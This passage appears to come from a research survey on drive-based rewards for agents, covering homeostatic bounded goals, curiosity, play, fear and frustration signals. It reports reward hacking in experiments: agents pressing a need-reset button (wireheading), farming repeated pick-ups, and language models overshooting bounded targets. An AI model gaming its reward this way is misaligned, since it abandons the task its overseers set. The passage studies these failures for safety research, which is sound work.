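Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the last term disappears and the result fails. Suppose the robot starts with a drive of 0.40. It can remove the whole drive at once, or first neglect itself until the drive reaches 2 and then remove all of it. Neglect gives a reward of −1.60 and recovery gives 2.00, so both plans total 0.40, although the second might ruin the battery. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the recovery reward is discounted to 1.80 because it comes a step later, so the second plan totals only 0.20, compared with 0.40 for the first.

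An agent that looks ahead will sometimes act before it has any deficit, which a thermostat that reacts only to the current temperature can't do. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared, because the animals learned to warm themselves when the signal came. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response, because a small early deviation prevented a larger one later.

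The proof concerns the best possible behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin used simulations to examine whether an agent finds it. They started agents 30 units from a set point and let them move one unit up or down per trial. A single agent never strayed more than 40 units from the set point in a million trials, and the average state of 100,000 agents converged on it. This was an easy test because the agents had only one need and two actions, both of which changed the need directly.

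The result also depends on the agent correctly judging how an outcome will affect it. Keramati and Gutkin propose that, because digestion is slow, the brain computes the reward from taste and texture, which ordinarily predict nourishment. This fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to work for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. The prediction can be wrong, as with saccharin, which animals seek for its sweetness even though it has no calories. When Keramati and Gutkin gave a simulated food an extra reward for being delicious, the agents kept eating past the set point.

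### A ceiling on total relief

The total also can't be greater than $D_0$, because a distance is never negative and so the equation's last term can only reduce the total. This holds for an episode of any length, with or without discounting. In the undiscounted case, the intermediate drives cancel and the total is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A robot that starts with a drive of 0.40 can earn at most 0.40 from satisfying its needs.

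The robot can't exceed the ceiling on its total reward by letting a need grow back and satisfying it again. Suppose it charges fully, runs the battery down to a deficit of 0.6 and recharges. The second charge earns 0.36, but the robot had already lost 0.36 as the battery ran down. A robot that earns a point for every dish it cleans has no ceiling, because it could keep dirtying plates and washing them. The ceiling exists only because the formula subtracts reward as needs grow, so a designer who rewards each meal without penalising the return of hunger removes it.

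Pihlakas (2024) argues in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* that bounded goals are safer because they lower the stakes of optimisation and so weaken the incentive for extreme actions. An agent that wants as much food as possible always has a reason to take more, whereas one that wants its food level within a range has a reason to stop, because too much food also defeats its goal. A homeostatic goal can still be a utility function, but one that peaks within the target range instead of rising without limit.

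Most useful agents will also have open-ended goals, such as earning money, which a ceiling on needs doesn't limit. Pihlakas therefore treats needs and other safety goals as soft constraints. The agent may trade them off a little, but their weight should grow steeply as the agent moves further outside the acceptable range, so that no amount of profit can outweigh a serious failure. For the open-ended goals, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, which make each additional gold coin worth less than the one before and encourage the agent to collect silver as well.

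### Benchmarks for bounded goals

Pihlakas turned these ideas into a set of small test environments, with Joel Pyykkö as co-author of the early versions. There are eight main environments and a simpler warm-up. In each, an agent moves around a grid with an open area of five by five tiles. In the warm-up, it only has to eat as much as it can. In the homeostasis environment, it loses points if its food level is too low or too high. Others add water that the agent also needs, gold and silver to collect, predators, food that stops growing back if the agent eats too fast, and a second agent that needs the same food.

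Pihlakas tested three standard learning algorithms, each with three neural network designs. Every agent trained for about a million steps, and Pihlakas repeated the training 100 times. For comparison, there was an agent that acted at random, an agent following hand-written rules, and the language model GPT-4o mini, which had only one trial per environment because of cost. These are average scores when the layout changed between episodes:

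| Environment | Random agent | Learning algorithms | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.85 | 0.50 to 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food homeostasis | −90.75 | −92.35 to −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and water homeostasis | −181.76 | −184.61 to −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food and water homeostasis, plus gold | −177.25 | −183.50 to −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
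| Food sharing | −87.45 | −90.08 to −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

One of the algorithms, DQN, did almost perfectly with unlimited food but did no better than chance once it had to keep food within a range. Using the same layout throughout training and testing helped only a little, raising the learning algorithms' best homeostasis score to −72.91. The hand-written rules show that the environment itself is manageable.

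These scores show that ordinary learners can fail at a bounded goal that a few simple rules achieve. They don't show that the agents were greedy, because an average of −92 could result from either overeating or starving. Scores can easily mislead. In another environment, which tests sustainable eating, the random agent scored 9.04 and the hand-written rules 0.64, because the random agent took so long to find any food that the food had time to spread across the map.

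### Language models with bounded goals

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and gave language models the numbers directly. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small models from 2024, with ten runs of 100 steps each on four tasks. At every step, the model received the rules, the full history, the current state and a separate score for each goal, and replied with the amount to consume.

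In the simplest task, the model had to keep one quantity near a target. The quantity changed at random by between −5 and +3 per step, so the model had to consume about one unit per step on average to offset the change. It earned one point per unit consumed, but overconsumption was a bad strategy for scoring points because of the penalty for straying too far from the target. When the quantity was more than 10 away, the model lost ten times the whole distance, so it lost 150 points at a level 15 too high.

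Both models largely succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, both often consumed far too much of one, and one model sometimes increased its consumption at every step. In another task, the models divided up to ten units per step between two open-ended goals, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. They often put everything into one goal, and did better when the prompt explicitly told them to balance the two. In the fourth task, which was to harvest a resource that grows back, one model took too much, and the other let the resource reach its maximum and then took too little.

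Many of these runs went well for tens of steps before the model's behaviour changed, while its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) was still far from full. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that the models usually didn't recover. They suggest several explanations, including that a model starts to copy the pattern of its own recent answers, or that its training never rewarded balance between goals. They didn't test these explanations, and they found the failure patterns by reading the logs.

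These experiments are weak evidence about drives, because the set point was an instruction in the prompt and the rewards were text that the models read but never trained on. They do show that telling an agent its goal is bounded, and showing it the penalty for excess, isn't enough to make it stop. Both models tested are now old, so current models may or may not fail in the same way.

### A button that resets the needs

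*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) directly tested whether the ceiling on relief keeps an agent from exploiting its own needs. The experiments used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Finishing a task earned up to 1 point, and slightly less the longer the agent took.

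Each agent also had three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. A new view relieved the need to explore a little, while picking up an object completely relieved the need to grasp, and opening a door did the same for the need to open. Each need started every episode at 0.5 and grew a little at each step, up to a maximum of 1. The set point was zero and the drive was the sum of the squared needs, so every episode began with a drive of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, which was also the most an agent could earn from relief.

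Metoyer then gave some agents a way to cheat by turning one of MiniGrid's seven actions, which otherwise does nothing in these tasks, into a button that set all three needs to zero. The first press of an episode could earn the full 0.75, and later presses earned whatever drive had built up since the previous press.

The agent was trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected, and makes actions with a high advantage more likely. Many programmers normalise the advantages, rescaling them to a standard size in each batch of experience. Metoyer tried DoorKey with and without normalisation at two rates of need growth, with 20 runs of two million steps for each setting. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes towards the end of training.

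| Task | Need growth per step | Normalisation | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In total, agents with the button solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, while agents without it solved it in 71 of 80. Metoyer had expected 6 of the 20 KeyCorridor runs with the button to succeed, but none did.

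Agents with needs also did worse than agents without them once the button was added. With normalisation on, agents that had no needs and learned only from the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs at the slower growth rate raised this to 20, and adding the button as well lowered it to 1.

Before each round of experiments, Metoyer wrote down predictions, 23 in all, of which nine failed. One of the nine was about why the needs helped when there was no button. Metoyer expected needs that keep growing to create urgency and so speed up learning. But agents whose needs grew at 1/160 per step took a median of 311,832 steps to solve DoorKey for the first time, while agents whose needs never grew back took 283,424. The help came mainly from one-off rewards that Metoyer had built in for picking up the key and opening the door. This matters for the wider case for drives, because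 a drive differs from a fixed bonus in that its strength rises and falls over time, and here the rise had no measurable benefit. Agents with only the need to explore also did worse than agents with a standard bonus for new views. They solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew very slowly and in none when it grew at 1/160 per step, compared with 17 for agents with the bonus.

Charging for the button restored the task. Metoyer tried four prices on DoorKey, with growth of 1/160 and normalisation on:

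| Cost per press | Runs solved | Median episode length | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 635 steps | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 627 steps | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 35 steps | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 22 steps | 0.0% |

In a simplified version of the grid, Metoyer calculated that an ideal agent would stop pressing at a penalty of about 0.011. PPO's behaviour changed somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, which fits the calculation. Metoyer had expected PPO to act less sensibly than the ideal agent at a penalty of 0.1, with about 17 of 20 runs still pressing and only 3 solving the task. Instead, only 7 runs kept pressing at least once per episode, and all 20 solved the task, though more slowly than agents without a button.

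### Why the agents failed

The reward gave the agents no reason to prefer the button to the task. An agent that never reaches the goal gets no task reward, so the ceiling limits its total to 0.75. A typical DoorKey layout takes 17 steps to solve, which earns 1 − 0.9 × 17/640, or about 0.98. Discounting at 0.99 per step reduces this to about 0.83, which is more than 0.75 even before counting any relief. The agent could also press the button on its first step, collect 0.75 and then go to the goal.

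Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task. In DoorKey, the best routes found pressed the button once or twice and then solved the task, earning at least 1.46 on every layout. The trained agents earned about 0.7 on the same layouts, less than half of what they could have, even though this was the measure PPO was training them to increase.

The PPO agents had also hardly learned to press. In DoorKey, they chose among the seven actions almost at random. A random agent presses on 14 per cent of steps, while the trained agents pressed on 6 to 10 per cent when the needs grew at the slower rate and 19 to 27 per cent at the faster rate. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Metoyer therefore says that PPO failed to learn the task and that its rate of pressing adjusted to how fast the needs grew, not that it learned to tamper.

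Metoyer suggests an explanation but hasn't tested it. An agent that acts at random presses the button about once every seven steps, so it collects most of the 0.75 early in the episode and keeps its needs low from then on. It then has little more to gain from relief except by timing its presses better. Reaching the goal would earn much more, but a random agent rarely reaches it. Normalisation may add to the problem, because frequent relief sets the scale against which PPO weighs the occasional success. The experiments can't confirm that normalisation has this effect. Without it, agents with the button still failed, but so did agents that had no needs, in all 20 runs.

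The reward formula suggests another cause, which is that pressing the button nearly eliminates the rewards that had guided agents from the key to the door. At the start of an episode, picking up the key removes a need of 0.5 and gives a reward of 0.25. Seven steps after a press, at the slower growth rate, the same need is only about 0.04, and picking up the key gives a reward of about 0.002. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents without needs never received those rewards and still solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs.

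Metoyer also wrongly predicted that at least a fifth of the agents that reached the goal and later failed would have partly learned the task before losing it, but only 7 of 77 had. Half of the runs reached the goal within about 27,000 steps, but mostly by chance, and the agents didn't learn from it. So for most of the agents that later failed, the button prevented learning rather than displacing something already learned.

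The ceiling removes the incentive to give up the task, as expected from the argument for bounded goals, but it doesn't ensure that a particular algorithm finds the better behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin's proof has the same limit, since it describes the best policy and PPO never came close to that policy.

### Wireheading and farming

Pressing the button is an example of wireheading, which means satisfying a reward signal by tampering with it instead of doing what it was meant to encourage. The button changes the need levels used in the reward formula, not the formula itself. A household robot would do the same if it reset its battery gauge to "full" without charging, but its battery would later die. Metoyer's agents had no physical bodies with real needs, so the only consequence of pressing the button was that the task went undone.

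Farming means repeating an action in the world because it keeps producing reward. Metoyer's agents could do this by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up, since every pick-up relieved the need to grasp. The household robot could farm its need for novelty by rearranging the same cupboard every morning. Farming is a form of reward hacking, but it does not involve tampering with the sensors or need levels. Protecting these from tampering stops wireheading but not farming, so designers need a different safeguard against farming.

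On DoorKey with normalisation on and no button, farming became more common as needs grew faster. No run farmed at growth rates of 1/160 per step or below, but 4 of 20 did at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. The ceiling on reward held, as the mathematics requires, but it did not prevent farming. Nine farming agents from an earlier round, with growth of 1/20, earned on average between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode from their needs, because they kept one need low while the other two rose to near their maximum.

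Metoyer also tested a reward without a ceiling, which gave a fixed bonus for each pick-up and door opening and no penalty for growing needs. Agents farmed in all 20 runs, picking up the key about 297 times per episode and earning about 77 points from the bonuses. Normalisation was off in these runs, and no agent with bounded needs farmed in that setting. Subtracting reward as needs grow therefore made a large difference, though it didn't prevent farming in every setting.

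Most of Metoyer's other failed predictions were about farming. Metoyer used a formula to predict how often agents would farm from the growth rate, the discount and the weight of the needs. It implied that stronger discounting would leave at most 2 farmers in 10 runs, but there were 7, as many as before. Metoyer also hypothesised that agents get stuck in farming before they find the goal, and expected that starting some agents in the goal room early in training would leave at most 4 farmers in 20. There were 10, compared with 9 without this change. Metoyer expected larger rewards for relief to cause more farming when normalisation was off, but found no farming at any reward size. Farming did not carry over to KeyCorridor either. Agents there repeatedly picked up the key early in training but had stopped by the end.

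The remaining two failures came from how Metoyer classified the runs. Metoyer predicted that agents wouldn't farm rewards if they could earn each one only once per episode, but all 10 runs met the definition of farming (more than five repeats per episode). Recordings showed that these agents were only prolonging their episodes. Metoyer also predicted that normalisation would increase the number of runs with more than five button presses per episode. Every run with the button exceeded five, with or without normalisation, because even random actions produce about 91 presses in a full-length episode.

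### What small grid worlds can show

Metoyer's result refutes the claim that a bounded reward is safe to give to any learner. The world was tiny, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The small size also helped, because Metoyer could search for the shortest solution to each layout and show that solving the task earned more reward than any alternative. In a real house, nobody can calculate the best possible behaviour, so an observer who saw a robot neglecting its work couldn't tell whether its reward was badly designed or it had learned badly.

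The experiments are much weaker evidence of how common such failures are. Farming was frequent in one task and had disappeared by the end of training in the other, although both involve a key and a locked door. Metoyer used one algorithm, PPO, with nearly the same settings throughout. One setting gives the algorithm a small bonus for varying its choices. Since the failed agents acted almost at random, a different bonus might change the outcome, and Metoyer calls the bonus the most important untested setting. A programming flaw also prevented door openings from affecting the agents' needs during the first episode in each of the 16 training copies of the world. Its effect on learning is unknown.

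The button was also unusually tempting because it was always within reach, worked every time and usually carried no penalty. A robot would probably have to find a way into its own sensors first, and that effort could act like Metoyer's penalty for each press. An agent that can rewrite its own software might need little effort. The penalty that worked, 0.1, is specific to DoorKey and to needs that grow at 1/160 per step, so a designer can't copy it into another system.

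Grid worlds also leave out the problem of recognising what satisfies a need. Metoyer's program always detects correctly when the agent has picked up a key, and Pihlakas's when it has eaten. A household robot has to work out from camera images whether a cupboard is really new or a child is really comforted, and it can be wrong, as an animal is when it mistakes saccharin for sugar. Neither set of experiments tests this kind of mistake, which can happen even when there is no button to press.

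## Turning seeking, play, fear and rage into signals

A robot with a low battery is short of something, so a set-point formula suits its need to recharge. Fear is different, because a robot doesn't need a certain amount of danger each day. SEEKING, PLAY, FEAR and RAGE respond mainly to events and opportunities, such as an unfamiliar cupboard, a willing playmate, a steep staircase or a jammed door. Designers usually turn such a drive into a number and add it to the reward for the task:

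$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{drive}}$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much the drive counts compared with the task. A fear signal has a minus sign.

The distinction isn't absolute, since rats play more after going without it for a while. Designers can also treat exploration as a need that builds up again after it is met, as Metoyer did.

### SEEKING as curiosity

The usual artificial version of SEEKING is curiosity, a reward for encountering what the agent doesn't yet know. Most versions need a world model, which is a part of the agent that learns to predict what it will observe after each action. The prediction error $e_t$ is the distance between the predicted observation and the real one. Designers have three main ways to compute the reward:

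- Prediction error rewards surprise: $r_t = e_t$.
- A novelty count rewards rarely visited places. A common version is $r_t = 1/\sqrt{N(s_t)}$, where $N(s_t)$ is the number of visits to place $s_t$ so far.
- Learning progress rewards improvement: $r_t = e_t^{\text{before}} - e_t^{\text{after}}$, where the two errors come from before and after the world model learns from the observation.

Suppose the household robot opens an unfamiliar cupboard three times and looks at a television showing static three times. With invented errors, the rewards might be:

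| Reward | Cupboard | Television |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Novelty count | 1, 0.71, 0.58 | 1, 0.71, 0.58 |
| Learning progress | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | about 0 each time |

The robot cannot predict the static, so a reward based on prediction error stays as high as it was at first. A reward based on counts falls for both, but only because the robot counts visits to a place. If it counted images instead, every frame of static would be new.

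In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested prediction error as the only reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents weren't rewarded for points or told when a game had ended. Agents that predicted compact features of the screen, instead of raw pixels, still scored more than random agents in 70 to 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks creates unfamiliar patterns, while losing the last life brings back the familiar starting wall, so a curious agent has a reason to stay alive. Curiosity worked partly because the games' designers built them to lead players from one new thing to the next.

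The same team then built a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents without curiosity never found it, while agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. When the team put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

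*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies watching television as reward hacking, because it is the behaviour that earns the most curiosity reward. A better learning algorithm might have saved Metoyer's agents from the button, but it would only make a curious agent better at finding the television. As one remedy, the paper considers rewarding changes in the prediction error instead of the error itself. The agent then gains reward when it turns to the television and loses about as much when it turns away, so the two roughly cancel, as in the set-point formula.

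### Newer tests of curiosity

Another remedy is to subtract the part of the error that no amount of learning can remove. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain once the world model has learned all it can:

$$r_t = e_t - \hat{e}_\infty$$

The reward for static is close to zero because the error and the estimate are about equal. A new cupboard has a low estimate, so the reward stays high until the robot knows the contents.

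Bhaskara and Wang tested this on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half always shows the same picture of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the other half shows a new random picture at every visit. The agent starts on the random side and takes 35,000 steps. The score is the world model's average error on the predictable cells, over five runs. A model that predicted mid-grey for every pixel would score about 7.07.

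| How the agent chose its moves | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error minus the true unlearnable part | 1.74 |
| Prediction error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| At random | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Novelty count | 5.59 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

The agents rewarded for prediction error stayed among the random pictures and learned essentially nothing about the predictable half. One-step learning progress did better, but still did worse than random moves. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to its reliance on a single observation, which makes it a very noisy estimate of how much error will remain. The result for counts is odd, because an agent that spread its visits evenly would spend half its time among the predictable cells, and random movers did well with about 43 per cent towards the end of training. Something other than the principle of counting probably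 held the count-based agents back.

Learning progress works better when the agent averages out the noise. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) use a second network to predict how large the world model's error was before its latest update, and reward the agent with the difference between that prediction and the current error. They tested this in a simulated maze with 2,176 places to visit. One version had a wall of flickering noise, and another showed a random photograph whenever the agent stood idle. Their agents visited the most places in both of these versions, but in the version without distractions they came slightly behind a rival method that rewards observations unlike those already in memory.

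The disadvantage was larger in MountainCar, a standard task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Without noise, an agent rewarded for learning progress reached 76.5 per cent of the possible combinations of position and speed, while one rewarded for disagreement among several world models reached 91.2 per cent. When the agent had an action that produced random observations, the figures were 67.0 and 61.0 per cent, but the lead for learning progress is uncertain because there were five runs and their results differed widely. With one of the versions of prediction error that Burda and colleagues had used, the share fell from 90.9 to 12.8 per cent. A designer therefore has to know roughly how much of the agent's world is unlearnable before choosing a signal.

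Language models add a complication, because much of what they appear to discover was already in their training data. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that today's language-model agents explore by varying their output, not out of curiosity. They say a curious agent must predict how its surroundings will respond, improve those predictions as it acts, choose actions that will improve them, and keep the improvement after its context window is cleared. They accept that a language model's predictions improve as observations build up in its context, but argue that the model doesn't choose its actions to bring about this improvement and loses it when the context is cleared.

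Part of this dispute is about the word "curiosity", but the proposal includes tests that could settle the rest. For example, researchers could offer an agent several equally useful actions, see whether it prefers the most informative one, and check that the preference disappears when they switch off the curiosity signal. WorldLLM does choose its actions this way. It keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language and revises them as it acts. In its tests, prediction error worked best, and learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate.

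### Surprise, pride and the rest of SEEKING

Some designers use a simulated emotion to set how much an agent explores. *Self-mediated exploration in artificial intelligence inspired by cognitive psychology* (Assunção, Castelo-Branco and Menezes, 2023) based its agents on a study in which people judged statements, some of them false, and could then ask for more information. The agents classified images of handwritten digits, half of which the researchers had mislabelled. A confident wrong answer produced high surprise, and accurate answers produced pride. A second part of the agent received only the emotion's current level and chose how many more images of the same kind to examine.

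The team trained 250 agents with surprise and 250 with pride. On average, exploration rose by 15.4 per cent as surprise increased, and 217 of the 250 agents learned to explore more when surprise was higher. Exploration fell by an average of 2.8 per cent as pride increased, although most of those agents learned to explore slightly more. A few that learned to explore much less pulled the average down. These results resemble the human ones, but the reward already favoured reducing surprise and raising pride. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to use exploration to manage a built-in emotion, but not that the emotion makes them explore better than a standard curiosity reward would.

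Curiosity covers only part of what Panksepp called SEEKING, which also drives the search for food, water and mates. A curiosity reward doesn't depend on hunger. Learning progress fades to nothing in a familiar world, so once the household robot knows every room, it gets no curiosity reward for looking for its charger, however low the battery is. A rat, by contrast, keeps foraging in territory it knows well. Researchers have several well-tested formulas for curiosity but no accepted one for the whole of SEEKING.

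### PLAY as self-chosen challenge

Designers of artificial play usually treat play as practice. Something the agent can't yet do or predict triggers play, and the signal is a forecast of how badly the agent will predict the result. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) put a simulated agent in a room ten metres square with one or two objects, such as a cone or a pyramid. The agent had no task. It could move, turn, and push objects that were within two metres.

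The agent had a world model and a second network, the self-model. In the most successful version, the world model worked backwards, inferring from images taken before and after an action what the action had been. The self-model forecast how large the world model's error would be over the next $T$ steps if the agent took a given action. If $\sigma(a)$ is the total forecast error for action $a$, the agent chose that action with a probability proportional to

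$$e^{\beta \sigma(a)}$$

so it usually picked the actions it expected to understand least. A higher $\beta$ makes it more likely to choose the very hardest.

At first the agents mostly moved around, and their prediction errors fell as they learned how their movements changed the view. Then the errors rose again because the agents had turned to the objects, which are harder to predict. The most successful kind of agent eventually had an object in view and within reach in about 60 per cent of frames, compared with less than 1 per cent for agents that moved at random. Agents that forecast 40 steps ahead later brought two objects together and pushed both, which agents that forecast only five steps ahead didn't do.

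The practice also made the agents' visual features more useful for recognising shapes. A simple classifier using those features could tell which of 16 shapes was in view 28.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.3 per cent with features from an agent that had the same world model but moved at random. With two objects in the room during training, the figures were 39.7 and 16.1 per cent.

This signal can fail in the same way as prediction error. If the agent presses an object into the floor, the object stays put however hard the agent presses, so the images don't reveal the force. The world model will always guess the force badly, so pressing objects into the floor stays attractive to the agent. Haber and colleagues weren't sure they had fixed this problem, and suggested learning progress as one possible improvement. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes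 an earlier robot, in the Playground Experiment, that used learning progress to choose the physical experiments that most improved its predictions of the effects of its own actions.

Neither version makes the practice safe. The simulated room contained nothing breakable, so the agents could push hard without causing damage. In a kitchen, the same rule would favour throwing glasses, at least until the robot could predict how they shatter. The designer has to make play safe by other means, such as confining it to a padded room or a simulation.

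The agents also choose their challenges only within a world that somebody else has set up. Amayuelas and colleagues treat originating the question itself as a separate and harder requirement. They found no language-model system that fully met it in 2026. The closest, AutoDiscovery, chooses its own questions about a dataset that people supply.

The clearest difference between all of this and Panksepp's PLAY is the lack of a playmate. When young rats wrestle, each invites the other, they take turns on top, and the stronger one holds back enough for the weaker one to keep playing. An agent that pushes cones around has nobody to invite and no reason to hold back. Haber and colleagues suggested adding other animate agents, whose actions the self-model would have to predict.

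Burda and colleagues came a little closer when they let curiosity control both paddles in the video game Pong. The rallies grew longer until they exceeded what the game software could handle. One partly shared network controlled both sides of this seemingly cooperative game, and neither side was stronger or could get hurt. Even two separate players with the same reward would have no reason to swap roles or to notice that the other had stopped enjoying the game.

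A designer could add a reward for evenly matched bouts, such as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of bouts the robot wins. The reward would peak at 0.25 when each side wins half the bouts and fall to 0.09 when the robot wins nine in ten. A strong robot would then have a reason to let a child win, but it could also earn the full reward by wrestling a frightened child and losing half the time. Recognising whether the partner wants to continue is harder than rewarding even matches. Social PLAY has no accepted formal model, although there are formulas for self-chosen practice.

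### FEAR as a learned danger signal

The standard way to make an agent avoid accidents is to give it a large negative reward for each one. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed why this can fail. A DQN agent learns from a memory of recent steps. Once it has learned to avoid accidents, they drop out of that memory, and the network gradually loses what it learned about them. The agent then returns to dangerous situations and has to have another accident before it relearns to avoid them.

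Their remedy is a separate network, the fear model, that estimates the probability $F(s)$ that state $s$ will soon lead to a catastrophe. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the program labels the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The fear model trains on equal numbers of both and never discards the dangerous ones. The agent then learns from the reward

$$r_t - \lambda F(s_{t+1})$$

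where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. If a step toward the stairs earns 0.3 for vacuuming, has an estimated danger of 0.8, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the robot's reward for it is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. It will tend to stop before it falls.

In a game called Adventure Seeker, a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill but dies if it goes over the edge. Ordinary agents learned to stay back from the edge, but they occasionally forgot and died again. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. They also did better at balancing a pole on a cart if the program labelled the last 20 states before a failure as dangerous. A warning of only about five steps came too late to save the pole.

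The Atari results were less uniform. In Asteroids, the fear penalty raised the score and reduced the number of deaths. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, ordinary agents never scored within the time allowed, but agents with the penalty learned to cross. In Seaquest, agents with the penalty scored more but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that these agents may have found a strategy in which extra points made up for the deaths, so a fear penalty doesn't guarantee caution when the task's rewards are high enough.

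The penalty can also make the agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward this loses, assuming an accurate fear model and task rewards between 0 and 1. If the best possible behaviour enters the danger zone at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, the best behaviour under the fear penalty loses at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ in average reward. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and 2 per cent of the time spent in the danger zone, the loss is at most 0.01. For a robot that has to work beside a staircase 40 per cent of the time, it could be as much as 0.2, a fifth of the highest possible reward. In Adventure Seeker $\lambda$ was 40, so even 2 per cent would allow a loss of 0.8.

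An inaccurate fear model is worse, because avoidance can preserve the error. Only visits that end well teach the model that a place is safe, so a robot that slips once in the hallway and then stays out of it never collects the evidence that would correct the fear.

More recent experiments confirm that too much avoidance interferes with learning. In *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, Kolonin and Krykov (2026) trained agents to play a simple game and had some of them weigh gaining reward and avoiding punishment equally. Those agents learned more slowly, and in some versions of the game couldn't learn at all, because punishment suppressed exploration. Each reward or punishment changes the value of everything the agent has done since the last one, so a single loss also lowers the value of any good new moves that came before it. This may be partly why the agents struggled.

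By contrast, *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) found that relearning often from memories of danger helped simulated agents that were meant to fear a predator as real mice do. The agents performed best when half of the remembered experiences were negative, though only five runs support this. The two results are compatible, because this experiment changed how often agents recalled danger, while the other changed how strongly punishment lowered the value of their actions.

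Sanchez, Sahin and Ororbia (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, gave agents a fear signal inspired by the early development of the amygdala. The signal switches on above a threshold and keeps agents away from states that end an episode. Changing the threshold produced a range of behaviours that the researchers compare to anxiety disorders in people.

One way to limit avoidance is to cap average fear but allow brief spikes. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a driving agent to do its task well while keeping its average fear within a tolerable range. A car could then join a motorway despite a brief spike in fear, but could not stay close behind a lorry for a whole journey. A safety violation ends the episode with a penalty large enough that any unsafe route scores lower than any safe one.

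These signals reproduce avoidance, but a rat also has innate fears, such as of the smell of a cat. Lipton's agents start with no fear and need a catastrophe before they can learn any. A designer could give a robot something closer to innate triggers by training the fear model on examples of falls and collisions in advance.

### RAGE as frustration

Anger is harder to compute than fear because it involves blame. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017), a survey of 52 papers, summarises a common psychological account in which anger requires harm to one's goals, someone responsible for it, and some feeling of power. Frustration requires only a blocked goal. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), which rates the emotions that language models express, likewise separates anger at a wrongdoer from frustration with a situation or with one's own limits.

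Most models of frustration begin with an expected reward that doesn't arrive. A simple version adds up the disappointments and lets old ones fade:

$$f_{t+1} = 0.8 f_t + \max(0,\ \text{expected reward} - \text{actual reward})$$

If the household robot expects a reward of 1 for opening a door that turns out to be jammed, its frustration is 1 after the first attempt, 1.8 after the second and 2.44 after the third. It is difficult to decide how this number should affect the robot's behaviour. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent already lowers its estimate of the door's value when an expected reward doesn't arrive, and eventually gives up, so a frustration signal adds something only if it changes that response.

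*Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models rage as a signal that delays giving up. After repeated disappointment, it temporarily protects the value the agent has learned for the goal and marks whatever is in the way as something to suppress. The effect fades as the agent's expectations adjust. This would help with a door that sticks, but it would be dangerous if a person were holding the door shut.

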